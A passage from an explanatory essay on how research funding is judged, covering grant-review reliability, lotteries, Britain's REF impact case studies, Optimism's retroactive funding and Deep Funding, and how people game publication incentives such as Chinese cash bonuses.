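Discussion raised agreement among the members of each panel from 0.09 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. One application, "Molloy", started with an average score of 3.0 in two panels. In one, the chair remarked that the reviewers had raised serious concerns for such a good score, and all three promptly worsened their scores from 4 to 5. The application finished at 50 in that panel and at 30 in the other.

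A funder normally sees only one panel, so it could easily mistake this kind of consensus for accuracy. Only twelve applications reached discussion in more than one panel, so the comparison is small. But a Finnish experiment with two panels and 65 applications also found that discussion did not make the results more reliable.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues examined 43 reviewers' individual critiques and scores for 25 applications and found no agreement about the applications' quality. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

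More reviewers would help, but a funder would need a lot of them. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, used data from 412 scientists who had reviewed 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviews of each. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from consistent differences between applications instead of from who happened to read them. For $k$ reviewers it is

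$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single review. With three reviewers, the usual number, reliability was 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one. Reaching even 0.5 would take twelve.

These figures probably understate how much reviewers agree in grant review as a whole. NIH eventually funded every application in both the Pier and the Forscher studies, some of them after revision, so the reviewers saw few very weak ones. Reviewers disagree more about how to rank applications when they are close in quality.

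Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of both successful and unsuccessful applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, two to four times the NIH figure. The funders used three to five reviewers per application, but would need between 8 and 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie research fellowships agreed more often. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement even before they conferred.

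Choosing or training reviewers more carefully may not help much. Hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15 percent more than ordinary panel members in a study by Hesselberg and colleagues, who had expected the specialists to agree more. Training brings little or no improvement either, according to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024).

Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because anyone can count past papers and grants. Reviewers who only counted these would agree closely, but they would ignore the research plan and strengthen the Matthew effect.

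### Do better scores predict better results?

Li and Agha studied 137,215 standard NIH project grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, degrees and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers, 14 percent fewer patents and 22 percent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 percent. So the reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

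*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. It analyzed only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. If we pick one grant at random from the more-cited half of these and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Seventeen percent of the grants with the best possible percentile, zero, produced no citations.

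The two results are similar. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustments, grants scored one standard deviation worse received 19 percent fewer citations, or about 54 fewer. Squaring 54/574 shows that scores account for just under 1 percent of the variation in citations, much as Fang and colleagues found. A funder with thousands of grants should care about an average difference of 15 or 20 percent, but an applicant who narrowly missed funding can fairly say that the score shows hardly anything about that particular project.

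Both studies also cover only projects that NIH funded, which narrows the range of scores, a problem statisticians call range restriction. If scores and quality both followed a bell curve, and scores explained 25 percent of the variation in quality among all applicants, they would explain only about 5 percent among the best-scoring tenth. Fang and colleagues deliberately narrowed the range further by cutting off their sample at the 20th percentile, because NIH has to choose among good applications. Their result therefore doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise a bad application.

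How well review scores predict success also depends on which outcome is measured. Li and Agha found that scores predicted best at the very top. Grants scored near the zero percentile, the best possible, had 0.05 more papers each in the most-cited 0.1 percent than grants around the 10th percentile, a difference large enough to double the average number. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was 0.0004. Fang and colleagues also found more citations for grants at the 2nd percentile or better, but little difference among the rest. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs therefore has more reason to trust the best scores than one that wants to rank ordinary good projects.

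Reviewers' apparent skill may partly reflect differences in funding. Fang and colleagues point out that NIH often cuts the budgets of grants it funds despite poor scores, and grants with smaller budgets will usually produce fewer papers.

### What happened to the rejected work?

Following rejected projects would remove the range restriction, but many of them never happen without a grant. Rejected papers are easier to follow because their authors can publish them elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers rejected by the International Conference on Learning Representations, an AI conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. Among these papers, reviewers' average scores still predicted citations to some extent. If the conference had accepted 10 percent more papers by taking the rejected ones with the best average scores, these would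 have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than rejected papers chosen at random.

Wang mainly set out to test the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017. The ticket is meant to save unusual proposals that one reviewer loves but that would be rejected on their average score. In Wang's data, papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than a random draw after controlling for average score. This is evidence against using golden tickets to raise average citations, but they are meant to find a few exceptional projects, and we can't tell from average citations whether they do. Wang also had no citation record for three in ten papers, and the reviewers judged finished papers instead of research plans.

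A closer test for grants came when an economic stimulus law gave one NIH institute extra money. The institute then funded 165 projects that it would otherwise have rejected, alongside 458 that had qualified in the usual way. Wang reports that the two groups did not clearly differ in citations per dollar. This suggests that the institute had been turning away projects much like the ones it funded, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

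### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

An average can hide a consistent bias against one kind of proposal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for this in a real competition at a US medical school for research ideas about hormone-related diseases. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who didn't know who had written them.

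Boudreau and colleagues ranked proposals by novelty. A librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard list for medical papers, and its novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered reviewers' scores by about 2.7 points out of 10. The drop was mainly in the most novel fifth, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

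Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant. This effect is causal, because reviewers were assigned at random and the same proposal did worse with those who knew its subject. The evidence on novelty is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for features such as length, references and the author's record, but they accept that very novel proposals may have had worse prospects on average. If so, the reviewers were right to give them lower scores, unless the funder wanted high-risk research.

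Later evidence is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study of a Swiss programme in which scientists with a record of novel work got lower ratings and fewer awards. But *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, found that among submissions to 49 journals, the more novel papers were more likely to be accepted. The results may differ because a finished paper can show that an odd idea worked and a proposal can't.

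That explanation doesn't fit Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* In that study, people were more likely to select proposals that human raters had called novel. Austrian reviewers may like novelty more than American ones do, or reviewers may be quicker to call a proposal novel if they admire it. A count of keyword pairs doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the proposal.

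### Backing people for longer

A funder can also ask reviewers to predict less. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists instead of projects, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. This is close to the tolerance for early failure and reward for later success in Manso's model. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly depended on NIH grants. They gave more weight to scientists in the second group whose careers before the appointments most resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists.

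After their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent. They also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that, after allowing for age, were cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

As with prizewinning topics, the committee may have known more than past publications show and picked people who were about to do great work anyway. Azoulay and colleagues reply that scientists who were simply rising stars would not have produced more flops. That reply is only partly convincing, because flops grew about as fast as total output, as they would in a bigger laboratory doing the same kind of work.

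Hits rose more than twice as fast as output, so greater output doesn't fully explain the increase. Prestige alone is also unlikely to explain it, since an appointment did little to increase citations to the investigators' old papers. But the scientists also got more generous funding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the funder's patience from that of the extra money. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. That seems fair, but the evidence comes from proven scientists, and the same freedom might help average ones less.

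### Drawing lots

If reviewers cannot tell apart the applications near the funding line, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder picks at random from the rest. Fang and Casadevall argued for this in *Research Funding*, saying that NIH scores among good applications were hardly better than chance. Wang cites an Australian study that simulated how 2,705 applications would have fared with different reviewers. Only 9 percent won funding in every simulation, and 59 percent of the 620 that were actually funded would sometimes have been rejected.

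The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Its reviewers decide only whether an idea is sound and could transform its field, and every idea that passes enters the draw. In 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany began using a lottery in a programme for daring ideas. Its jury first picked some favourites to fund, and the foundation then drew lots. The British Academy began using a lottery in 2022 for its small grants of up to £10,000.

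Evaluations of grant lotteries have mostly measured whether researchers accept them and who applies. Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured the lottery by about two to one, according to Wang, and scientists elsewhere tended to accept lotteries after peer review but not instead of it. The British Academy has reported that researchers from ethnic minorities have submitted more applications and received more awards since its trial began. The lottery may have removed a bias near the funding cutoff, or the publicity may have attracted different applicants.

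In principle, a lottery is also the best way to learn what a grant achieves. Winners and losers are equally good on average, so the selection objection to the Howard Hughes study would not apply. But if citations varied as much as they do among NIH grants, a simple comparison would need roughly 1,600 winners and 1,600 losers to detect a 20 percent difference reliably. A scheme that makes a few dozen awards a year would take decades to make 1,600.

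Wang's results suggest limiting the lottery to applications with almost the same score. Average scores did better than a lottery among all the rejected papers, so drawing lots among all applications would throw away useful information. Drawing lots among near-ties loses little of that information and can save the hours the panel would have spent arguing over them.

### Can AI help to review grants?

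Since 2023, NIH has forbidden its reviewers to use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly to protect confidentiality. Other funders have experimented with AI, including the la Caixa Foundation in Spain, which tested models trained on its past decisions. The models flag proposals with little chance of success, and people check those proposals before rejecting them. This can save time, but a model that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat them, including any unfairness to unusual ideas.

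Machado's Austrian study compared people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o was no more likely to approve the proposals that people rated as more novel. A newer model might choose differently, and the selections alone don't show whether the people or the model chose better. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) showed that models can also forecast citations from a paper's title and abstract, but that is a different task from judging a plan before anyone has carried it out.

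AI could supply the dozen reviews per application that Forscher and colleagues called for at very little cost. But their formula assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, and twelve reviews from one model may agree closely because they all contain the same mistake.

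## Can work be paid for after its benefits appear?

A funder that doubts its reviewers' forecasts can pay for benefits after they appear. Britain has done this since 2014 with part of the money it gives universities for research. Optimism, a blockchain network, has done it for public software since 2021. The judges don't have to predict whether a project will succeed, but they still have to decide how large a benefit was and who caused it.

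### Britain's impact case studies

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses research at British universities about every seven years. Public funding bodies use the results to help decide how to divide around £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team preparing the next round. Panels grade each department's publications, its research environment and its impact, meaning the effects of its research outside academia. The panels include academics and people who use research in their work, such as doctors and civil servants.

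Departments show their impact through case studies of a few pages each. Suppose a department ran a trial that found exercise works as well as surgery for a common knee injury. Its case study would describe the trial, cite up to six publications and explain how hospitals came to do 3,000 fewer operations a year. It would also list up to ten outside sources that could confirm this account, such as a letter from a hospital.

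The panel then grades the benefit's reach and significance on a scale from unclassified to four stars. *The Evaluation Scale* (Derrick and Samuel, 2016) quotes the official definitions, in which significance is the intensity of the effect and reach is its spread among the people it could have affected. A treatment that helps all 200 patients with a rare disease can therefore score well on reach despite the small number of patients.

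| | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of impact in the total grade | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Case studies submitted | 6,975 | 6,781 | Due November 2028 |
| When the research appeared | 1993–2013 | 2000–2020 | 2008–2028 |
| When the benefit occurred | January 2008 – July 2013 | August 2013 – December 2020 | August 2020 – July 2028 |

The REF's time limits exclude research that takes too long to produce benefits. The first light-sensitive protein used in optogenetics, published in 2002, would be too old for a case study in 2029 even if it led to a cure for blindness in 2027. Benefits to other researchers don't count as impact because the REF assesses them separately. This excludes most of the benefits of Benjamini and Hochberg's method for limiting false discoveries.

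The REF 2029 (2025) impact rules require a department with 45 researchers to submit exactly four case studies. These should be its strongest and need not represent its research as a whole. A department with four great successes and nothing else can therefore score as well as one with forty. The limit keeps the panels' work manageable, but the grade measures a department's best results, not its total benefit.

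### Who caused the benefit?

REF 2029 requires the research to have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the benefit, meaning that the benefit would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without the research. If the panel decides that the research fails this test, the case study gets no stars.

This tests counterfactual impact, but research either passes or fails, and several departments can pass for the same benefit. In the earlier example of a discovery worth 18, removing either the theory or the instrument left nothing, and removing the analysis left 12. All three contributions would probably pass, so three departments could each submit a case study about the full value of 18. Each department must say what its own research added and acknowledge other important contributions, but the rules don't require their shares to add up to 100 percent.

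There is a good reason to let more than one university claim credit for the same benefit. A pilot panel for REF 2014 worried that dividing the credit too strictly would discourage collaborations such as medical trials run by many hospitals and universities together. Double counting also costs the funding bodies nothing, because the total budget is fixed and the money only moves towards departments that work with others.

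The university where the research took place keeps the credit, even if the researcher has left. A university therefore can't raise its impact score by hiring someone whose work elsewhere has already produced benefits.

The panels had no good way to check what would have happened without a department's research, because no department has a reason to mention a rival laboratory that was about to get the same result. Derrick and Samuel interviewed 62 health and biomedical evaluators in early 2014, before they scored any case studies. Some expected a fairly straight path from a good study to a clinical guideline and then to better treatment. Eighteen said luck played a part, for example through having coffee with the right person at the right moment.

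The evaluators also disagreed about whether the quality of the research should matter. Twenty-nine saw a link between good research and benefit to society, and another 17 saw only a weak one. Fourteen worried about rewarding harm. Several mentioned the discredited research linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which had an enormous effect because parents stopped vaccinating their children. These interviews took place before the panels met, so the evaluators may have changed their minds later.

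### What the panels read

Richard Watermeyer interviewed 32 panel members in the social sciences, arts and humanities after the 2014 exercise. In his article with Jennifer Chubb, *Evaluating 'impact' in the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF)* (2019), the panel members describe the supporting evidence as "underused". One panel member quoted in Wonkhe's *REF impact* said the panel had been told to leave this evidence alone unless there was a problem, "So really we ignored it".

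The 2029 rules keep the same approach. Panels must judge the case study as written, without following its links. The REF team will use the sources to audit a proportion of case studies, which should deter outright invention. Audits will do less to deter exaggeration, because a grateful charity has little reason to refuse a university a flattering letter.

Universities therefore had good reason to invest in the writing. According to Watermeyer's *Towards a cartography of impact* (2016), some hired copywriters and science writers, and some held mock assessments with people who had served on earlier panels or would serve on the real ones. Panel members often told him that they struggled to look beyond researchers' attempts to "sell" their stories.

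*Writing impact case studies* (2020), by Bella Reichard, Mark Reed and colleagues, compared case studies from departments where all of them had scored very high with those from departments where all had scored low, because the REF doesn't publish scores for individual case studies. Of the high-scoring ones, 84 percent named specific groups who had benefited and gave evidence of how much, compared with 32 percent of the low-scoring ones. The high-scoring texts also connected causes to effects more explicitly and expressed less uncertainty than academic writing usually does.

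This doesn't prove that good writing won stars, because large, obvious benefits are easier to write about clearly. But an honest account of research that was one influence among many will contain words like "may" and "partly". If panels mark accounts down for such words, even unconsciously, departments will learn to leave them out.

### Which benefits are easiest to show?

A department can only claim a benefit that it can document. Greenhalgh and Fahy (2015), in *Research impact in the community-based health sciences*, read all 162 case studies submitted to one health panel in 2014. Most described quantitative research, most often randomised trials, and a direct path from research to benefit. The research had influenced clinical guidelines in 122 of the case studies, but only 44 reported less illness and 25 reported fewer deaths.

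Citing a guideline is easy, but showing that fewer people died takes years of data and a comparison with patients who were treated differently. So the panels often judged a proxy for the benefits, even though the benefits had supposedly already appeared.

Researchers in less applied subjects feared that they would have nothing to submit. Panel members told Watermeyer that they felt protective of their own fields and that complete impartiality was impossible. Senior panels compared scores across subjects to limit this bias, but some panel members thought the comparison pushed them towards giving a similar share of top grades in every subject, whatever the case studies deserved.

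Assessing impact broadened who received credit. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (Wagner, Rahal and Mills, 2026) found that women were 38 percent of the researchers named in the 2021 case studies, but 34 percent of the researchers who wrote the publications that universities submitted. Women's share differed greatly by the kind of benefit, at 48 percent in case studies involving charities and 18 percent in those involving patents. These figures describe which work universities chose to submit, so they don't show whether panels scored men and women differently.

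Case studies name the researchers, who may not be the people who turned the research into a benefit. In 2029 departments will be able to list other people, such as technicians and students, but the panels won't see that list.

### Was it worth the cost?

The whole exercise cost £246 million in 2014 and £471 million in 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023). The impact component cost universities £55 million in 2014 and £141 million in 2021, or about £8,000 and £21,000 per case study. UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* warns that the method of estimating costs changed between the two exercises, and that universities submitted 76,000 staff in 2021, up from 52,000 in 2014.

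Spending money to polish case studies made sense for a single university. Watermeyer cites estimates that a successful case study in 2014 could bring in £375,000 or more, and that a four-star case study earned as much as seven four-star publications. But if two universities each spend £20,000 on polishing and improve their case studies equally, the split of funding stays the same and they have spent £40,000 between them.

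Defenders of the REF can reply that assessing grant applications costs proportionally more. UKRI puts the cost of the 2021 exercise at 3 to 4 percent of the money it distributes, compared with about 12 percent for project grants. The impact part cost a similar share, at £141 million, or 4 percent of the £3.5 billion allocated for impact (a quarter of £2 billion a year for seven years).

RAND Europe, a research institute, evaluated the 2014 process and found that panel members considered it fair and robust, according to the review *Research impact*. But many of them thought the scoring was too crude, since most case studies got three, three and a half or four stars. Watermeyer's interviewees also said that academics and outside users worked well together. These reports are useful evidence that the panels were conscientious, but weaker evidence that they were right, because reviewers of grant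 applications also came to agree during discussion while different panels diverged in their judgements.

UKRI's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 impact case studies* also reports that the underlying research was unusually well cited. In medicine and the life sciences, 9.7 percent of the papers were among the most-cited 1 percent in the world. So universities did not generally build their case studies on poor research, though citations can't show whether the claimed benefits were real.

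The final REF 2029 rules came out on 11 November 2026. Roberts (2026) says in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* that they run to about 531 pages and allow AI only for internal administration, leaving people to judge quality.

### Selling the credit in advance

Universities can wait for the REF because they have other income. A programmer working alone usually can't, so Optimism's 2021 proposal, developed with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, relied on investors to fund the work until the reward was paid.

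Suppose a programmer needs $50,000 to write a free tool. An investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that voters will judge the tool to be worth a $400,000 reward in three years, and otherwise expects no payment. The expected payment is $80,000, which is worth about $60,000 today if the investor wants a return of 10 percent a year. The investor can therefore pay the programmer $50,000 now in exchange for any later reward.

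The proposal plausibly assumes that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Under this scheme, investors still have to forecast what will be useful before the work starts. They have an advantage over a grant committee because they lose their own money when they are wrong, and only one of them has to believe in an unusual idea.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a similar scheme in 2014, called certificates of impact. Someone who does a good deed issues a certificate for it and can sell the certificate, and the buyer then owns the credit. An early investor can resell the certificate to a philanthropist once the benefit is clear. Sellers should ask for enough money that they would be equally happy if they had neither done the deed nor received the money.

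In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, tested the idea in a project called the Impact Purchase. They had about $1,000 to spend in each round and bought, among other things, a share of the credit for a blog post on whether matching people's donations makes them give more. The trial showed that people would sell credit for work they had already done, but it was much too small to attract investors or to show whether anyone would start new work in the hope of selling a certificate.

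Certificates also depend on everyone treating the buyer as the person who did the good deed, but people may go on admiring the author instead. And if five people worked on a project, nothing stops each of them from selling a certificate for all of it.

Harmful projects are a more serious problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who writes as Ofer pointed out in 2022 that a certificate can't be worth less than zero. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $3 million of harm. On average it does $1 million of harm, so nobody should start it. But its certificate will be worth either $1 million or nothing, so an investor who ignores the harm would pay up to $500,000 for it. The final buyers could refuse to pay for any project that looked too dangerous at the start, however well it turned out. But they would then have to judge what someone could have predicted, which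 retroactive funding was meant to avoid.

### Optimism's rounds

Optimism has run the largest trial of what is called retroactive funding. It set aside a fifth of its digital tokens, about 859 million OP, for the purpose.

| Round | Budget | What people voted on |
|---|---|---|
| 1, late 2021 | $1 million | Projects |
| 2, early 2023 | 10 million OP | Projects |
| 3, winter 2023–24 | 30 million OP | Projects |
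| 4, mid-2024 | 10 million OP | Measures of use |
| 5, autumn 2024 | 8 million OP | Projects, for Optimism's core software |
| 6, late 2024 | 2.4 million OP | Projects, for Optimism's governance |
| Season 7, 2025 | 16 million OP | Scoring algorithms |
| Season 8, 2025 | At most 5 million OP | Scoring algorithms |

About two dozen people could vote in the first round, and nearly 150 could in the third. The third round paid out tokens then worth roughly $100 million, and more than 600 projects applied. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken a voter over 100 hours, so most projects got attention from only a few voters.

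Under the rules of the third round, this lack of attention could leave a project with no reward. Each voter proposed an amount for any projects they chose, and a project needed votes from at least 17 people to receive anything. Its reward then depended on the median, or middle, amount. A famous app would qualify if 60 people each proposed 40,000 OP for it, but an obscure piece of code that the app could not run without would get nothing if only 16 experts voted for it, even if each proposed 100,000 OP.

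Using the median of the proposed sums protected the round against a few voters proposing absurd amounts for their friends. But the minimum of 17 votes favoured popular projects and could be gamed. The developer of a project with 14 votes would gain more by persuading three more people to vote on it than by improving the software.

In its fourth funding round, Optimism asked people to vote on measures instead of projects. Voters gave weights to 16 statistics, such as how many transactions an app handled, and a formula used the weights to divide the money. Voters no longer had to read hundreds of applications, and an unknown app with many users could now do well.

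It also opened another way to game the system. If a transaction costs one cent, a developer can make 100,000 of them between their own accounts for $1,000. Optimism included measures that counted only accounts it had reason to trust. Another defence is to base rewards on the fees users pay, since fake users have to pay them too. That works only while each extra dollar of fees earns less than a dollar in rewards. Above that, faking activity is profitable, as it would be for the drug company that bought its own pills.

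In Season 7, the voters, whom Optimism calls citizens, chose between whole scoring algorithms. According to cerv1.eth's *Retro Funding S7*, one category rewarded apps for usage, for growth in the money people had deposited in them and for helping Optimism's related networks work together. Rewards came in six periods during the season, and Cervone's *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round* announced the first. Frequent payments are easier to live on than one payment after several years, but they reward whatever changes the statistics within weeks. The original idea was to wait until the value of the work was clear.

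Blockchain statistics also miss some kinds of work. In reply to *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*, a new member asked whether there would still be room for people who contributed design, storytelling or community work instead of code.

The budget then shrank. Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* recommended a 69 percent cut, partly because of market conditions and partly because retroactive funding had yet to prove effective in the long run. *Optimism Gov Summary* lists two early reports on what the Season 7 money had achieved, both by Open Source Observer, which had also built the Season 7 algorithms. An assessment by an organisation that had not helped to run the scheme would be more convincing.

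In January 2026 Optimism paused retroactive funding for at least twelve months. Its *Guide to Season 9* (2026) explains that letting the community allocate money no longer fitted its strategy, which now centred on business customers. Roughly 775 million of the original 859 million OP was still in reserve, so only about a tenth had gone to the intended recipients, and Optimism planned to propose other uses for some or all of the remainder.

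A company can drop a good programme because its priorities change, so the pause doesn't show that voters judged badly. But retroactive funding depends on people trusting a promise for years, and this sponsor could change its mind after a little over four years.

### Letting AI divide the credit

In December 2024, Buterin and others started a different experiment, Deep Funding, with an initial $250,000. Most software depends on other software, which has its own dependencies, so rewarding an app fairly means deciding how much credit to give each of the thousands of pieces of code it relies on. No committee could examine the tens of thousands of links between them.

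In Deep Funding, anyone can submit an AI model that assigns a weight to every link, meaning the share of a program's credit that should go to each piece of code it uses. Human jurors then check a small random sample. A juror sees two pieces of code that the same program uses and says which was more valuable to it, and by how many times. The organisers score each model by how far its weights are from the jurors' answers:

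$$\text{error} = \sum_j \left(\ln\frac{w_{a_j}}{w_{b_j}} - \ln r_j\right)^2$$

Here $w_{a_j}$ and $w_{b_j}$ are the model's weights for the two pieces of code in comparison $j$, and $r_j$ is the juror's estimate of how many times more valuable the first piece is than the second. Because of the logarithms, a model ratio that is double the juror's counts as the same size of error as one that is half the juror's.

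Suppose a digital wallet uses three pieces of code, A, B and C. One juror says A is three times as valuable as B, and another says B is twice as valuable as C.

| | Weights for A, B, C | Error on A and B | Error on B and C | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Model 2 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 |

Model 1 is closer to the jurors' comparisons, so the organisers use its weights to divide the money, or give them more influence if they combine several models. This example has only two juror comparisons, but in a real round a few hundred could help to choose the weights for every link.

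The random checks are a good defence against gaming. A model's developer doesn't know which links the jurors will see, so favouring a friend's code anywhere risks a worse score. But a single favour among thousands of links would probably still succeed, because the jurors check so few.

But the models compete to predict the jurors' ratings, which may be wrong. A juror who uses project A every day and has never heard of project B will tend to rate A higher, so the best-scoring model will learn to favour familiar names. An early contest had models predict how much money pairs of projects had received in past funding rounds, which would teach them any popularity effects in those rounds. AI developers face the same difficulty with reward models, which can learn the biases of the people whose ratings they are trained on.

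The jurors' question also doesn't account for how easily a contribution could be replaced. A juror could reasonably call a piece of code essential because a wallet can't run without it. But if any competent programmer could rewrite that code in a day, its counterfactual impact is one day's work.

### Did people do anything differently?

If people would have done the same work anyway, paying for its benefits may still be fair, but the payment isn't an incentive.

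The 2014 REF can hardly have prompted most of the research it rewarded. The research could date back to 1993, and its benefits had to occur between 2008 and July 2013. The funding bodies settled the detailed rules only in 2011 and 2012, so much of the work was finished before anyone knew how panels would grade it.

The clearest change was in how universities documented their work. They brought in new writers, ran mock panels and kept files of letters from grateful organisations. The REF's own staff accept in Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski's *REF 2029 Town Hall* (2026) that the exercise "inevitably drives behaviour" because money depends on it. But they don't say whether researchers now produce more benefits or only record more of them.

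REF scores can't show whether rewarding impact made research more useful. *An analysis of the contributions of the Collaborations for Leadership* reports that the share of case studies with three or four stars rose from 84 percent in 2014 to 88 percent in 2021. Research may have become more useful, but universities had also had seven years to learn what panels liked. Every British university came under the REF at the same time, so there are none outside it to compare them with. A better test would compare Britain with similar countries, before and after 2014, on something that universities don't write themselves, such as how often government documents cite academic research.

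Optimism's payments probably helped some developers continue their work, but it's doubtful that many people started work because of them. Each round changed the eligible categories, the method of judging or both. Someone starting a project in early 2023 could not have known that Optimism would judge apps by transaction statistics in 2024. Investors faced the same uncertainty, and there is little evidence that they funded much work in the hope of a later reward.

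The pause could help show whether the rewards encouraged people to write public software for Optimism. If they did, such work should now decline compared with similar networks. But Optimism's new strategy may drive away the same developers for other reasons, so a researcher would have to separate its effect from that of the pause.

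## How do people game research rewards?

Suppose a university pays $1,000 for every paper its researchers publish. Anna gives up some weekends to finish a useful study that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Ben abandons a five-year project and does three quick studies instead. Carl pays a company to write a paper with invented data. All three raise the university's paper count, so the university can't tell from the count what kind of work it paid for.

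Anna has done more real work, which is what the university wanted. Ben has shifted his work towards what the university measures, as the theory of measured and unmeasured effort predicts. Whether that is a loss depends on how valuable the long project was. Carl has produced a false signal. An empty signal, such as one study split into three papers, is not a lie but adds just as little.

### Cash for papers

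*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) examined 110,870 papers submitted to the journal *Science* from 2000 to 2009. Eleven of the 30 countries compared introduced a publication incentive in that decade. The estimates adjust for spending on university research, lasting differences between countries and worldwide trends.

| Incentive | Countries | Submissions | Papers published | Acceptance rate |
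|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus to the author | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2%, not significant | −32% |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% | +11%, not significant |
| Money for the institution | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21%, not significant | −7%, not significant |

Cash bonuses seem to have encouraged researchers to submit papers to leading journals even when acceptance was unlikely. South Korea paid about $3,000 for a paper in a leading journal, and *Science* accepted 7.3 percent of submissions, so a submission with average odds was worth about $220 in expected bonus. The extra papers may have been honest work that belonged in less selective journals, in which case the bonuses only shifted researchers' effort. Even so, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) points out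 that rejected papers go on to other journals, where they take up the time of more editors and reviewers.

The evidence that cash produced no extra publications is weak, though. The margin of error around the 2 percent fall runs from a 46 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. The drop in the acceptance rate was also no longer statistically significant once Franzoni and colleagues controlled for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors. The result for promotion and salary rests on two countries, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot test causality.

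China had the largest publication bonuses. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 bonus policies from 100 Chinese universities and found payments of $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The physics department at Nanjing University started the practice around 1990, at $25 a paper. Nanjing then led China's universities in international publications for seven years in a row, and other universities adopted the bonuses.

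The bonuses probably led to all three responses. Several Chinese case studies found that bonuses made researchers more productive. China's output of international papers rose from about 13,000 in 1995 to 232,000 in 2013, but it is hard to say how much of that growth the bonuses explain, because research spending rose even faster, from $5 billion to $178 billion. Quan and colleagues also cite reports of researchers choosing quick projects over long ones (shifted work), and of others buying ghostwritten papers or selling places on the author list (false signals).

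Another shift was from Chinese journals to foreign ones. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) describes how health workers in China learned from a paper in an American medical journal that the new coronavirus spread between people. The public was furious, and in February 2020 two ministries banned direct cash rewards for individual papers.

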